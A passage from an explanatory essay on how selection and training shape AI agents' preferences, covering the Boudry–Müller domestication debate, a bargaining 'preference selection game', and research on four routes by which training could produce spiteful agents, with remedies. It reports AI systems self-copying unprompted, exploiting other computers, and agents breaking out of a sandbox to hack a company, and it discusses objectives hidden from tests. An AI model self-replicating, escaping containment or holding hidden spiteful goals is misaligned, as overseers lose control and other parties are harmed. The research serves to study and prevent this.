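Boudry replied that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Müller and his co-authors had also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have so many different selectors that the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry compares this to crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders with different preferences shaped without a central plan. He thinks this diversity makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

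Domestication helps owners control their own agents, but the theory of delegation implies that it doesn't stop them from choosing agents that leave them all worse off. The two firm owners who paid sales bonuses had full control over their managers, yet both earned lower profits. Thousands of owners could each make the same choice in the same kind of market.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave in tests, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this but notes that breeders worked the same way for millennia. The problem could still be serious, because selection on test results can't remove an objective that makes no difference in the tests. In the hawk-dove game, for example, the share of unrecognised fighters can drift as high as two thirds of the population without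 changing how often fights occur, and average payoffs drop only when agents start to recognise them.

The two sides also disagree about urgency. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Readers of Boudry's later essay pointed out that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape weakens the claim that humans fully control AI systems. It would lead to natural selection only if the systems that escaped left more copies than others and passed on whatever had helped them do so.

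### When people choose their agents' objectives

Hadfield and Koh consider it an open question which AI preferences evolution would select, and refer to Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's analysis as a starting point. They distinguish this question from a *preference selection game*, in which people choose reward functions for their AI agents, which then bargain on their behalf. An owner can set an AI agent's preferences much more freely than those of a human negotiator, who already has their own.

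Suppose two agents bargain over 10 units. Each has a minimum it will accept, and they split whatever is left above the two minimums evenly. With minimums of zero, each gets 5. If one owner raises its agent's minimum to 4, that agent gets 7 and the other gets 3. If the second owner does the same, each agent gets 5 again. Either owner could then raise its agent's minimum to 6 and get 6, leaving the other with 4. But if both do this, the agents can't agree and both owners get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a race to the bottom, in which the freedom to shape agents' preferences destroys the surplus they are bargaining over.

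### Four routes to spite

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This is broader than a negative care weight because it includes a desire for revenge and hostility to particular groups. They worry about spite because it makes conflict more attractive. If a fight destroys 3 units for each side, an agent with a care weight of −1/3 counts the other side's loss as a gain of 1, so its total loss is 2 rather than 3.

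They describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

1. **As a commitment.** Other agents give way because they believe the spiteful one will accept large losses in a conflict. This is the effect that makes spite profitable when actions are strategic substitutes.
2. **As a direct route to a high score.** If training keeps the agent with the highest score, harming the others helps it win, even if they don't react. The weight of −1/(N − 1) in a ranked population is an exact version of this.
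3. **By imitation.** A model may learn from people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, or from human feedback that approves of it.
4. **By faulty generalisation.** A motive that was useful in training may extend to situations where it only does harm.

The theory of preference evolution covers the first two. The others don't require a population or competition between agents, so they could affect a model trained alone.

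A threat that works can lead to the fourth. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection by defecting forever. While both cooperate, neither carries out the punishment, so training doesn't correct it even if it is far too harsh. The researchers add that a network may learn a simple desire to hurt defectors more easily than it learns to calculate when punishment is worthwhile.

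### What the proposed remedies would change

One proposal is to select models on absolute rather than relative performance. This is difficult in a population of fixed size, because each new copy of one agent replaces another agent, so selection is relative even if the program records absolute scores. A developer could remove the incentive to harm competitors by testing each candidate separately with the same set of partners, so that hurting a partner doesn't lower another candidate's score.

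That would block the second route but not the first. In the two-firm market, a spiteful candidate would still outscore a selfish one against a test partner that adapts to it, but not against one that keeps its output fixed. Developers could so test candidates against partners that don't adapt, but those tests wouldn't show how well a candidate handles partners that do adapt.

The researchers also suggest removing games of strategic substitutes from training and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers would have to identify games of substitutes by how agents respond to each other, not by how competitive the games look. For example, the shared fund with diminishing returns looks cooperative but selects for spite, and an arms race can select for care. Removing every game of substitutes may be unnecessary. In DiGiovanni's simulations, agents with a single care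 weight for two kinds of game stayed practically selfish, rather than becoming spiteful, when 70 percent of play was in the kind that selects for spite.

Adding a prosocial reward has different effects depending on where the developer adds it. If it goes only into the objective that agents learn from, selection on individual payoffs can remove it again. If it goes into the score that determines how many copies an agent leaves, it changes what selection favours. Suppose that score is an agent's own payoff plus g times its partner's. In a large population with visible objectives, the stable care weight is then

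α* = (R′ + g) / (1 + gR′)

This is the formula for assortment with g in place of σ, so counting a partner's payoff has the same effect on the stable weight as pairing similar agents. In the two-firm market, g must be one half just to bring the firms from spite back to selfishness. At that value, two selfish firms score 0.167 each, while a spiteful firm facing a selfish one scores 0.165. If objectives are hidden and five agents compete for places, setting g to one quarter cancels the effect of ranking.

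A developer that trains both agents can include the partner's payoff in each agent's score. After release, customers may copy whichever agents earn the most for them, and they have no reason to count a rival's profit. This change to the score would then stop working for prompts and fine-tuned versions that customers select themselves.

None of this would remove spite that a model learned from human examples or that arose from poor generalisation. To address those causes, the researchers suggest filtering the training data and searching for situations that provoke conflict, so that training can penalise spiteful responses. They still want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, so developers need tests that distinguish deterrence from spite.

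### Whether less spiteful agents are easier to exploit

If other agents know that an AI is not spiteful, they may offer it worse deals. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk take this risk seriously but expect it to be small, because other agents may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may have committed to a course of action regardless of them. The researchers also expect their proposals to matter most when developers have failed to give an AI the intended goals, and in those cases the AI's losses would not necessarily be losses for humans.

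If other agents can't detect spite, removing it doesn't invite exploitation, but spite also has no value as a commitment. In the two-firm market, a firm's profit rises from 0.094 to 0.098 if it becomes selfish against a spiteful rival and the change is hidden. If the change is visible, the firm's profit falls to 0.090 and its rival's rises to 0.120. The objection that removing spite invites exploitation is therefore strongest where spite arises because it works as a commitment. It doesn't apply to spite that comes from ranking, imitation or poor generalisation, as long as that spite stays hidden.

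When agents can recognise each other, if only one developer removes spite from its agents, it takes a small loss and its rival makes a larger gain. If both remove it, both earn more. Either could then gain by secretly restoring it, but only if the rival later noticed and gave way. An agreement between them would therefore depend on someone being able to check the agents' objectives before they compete.
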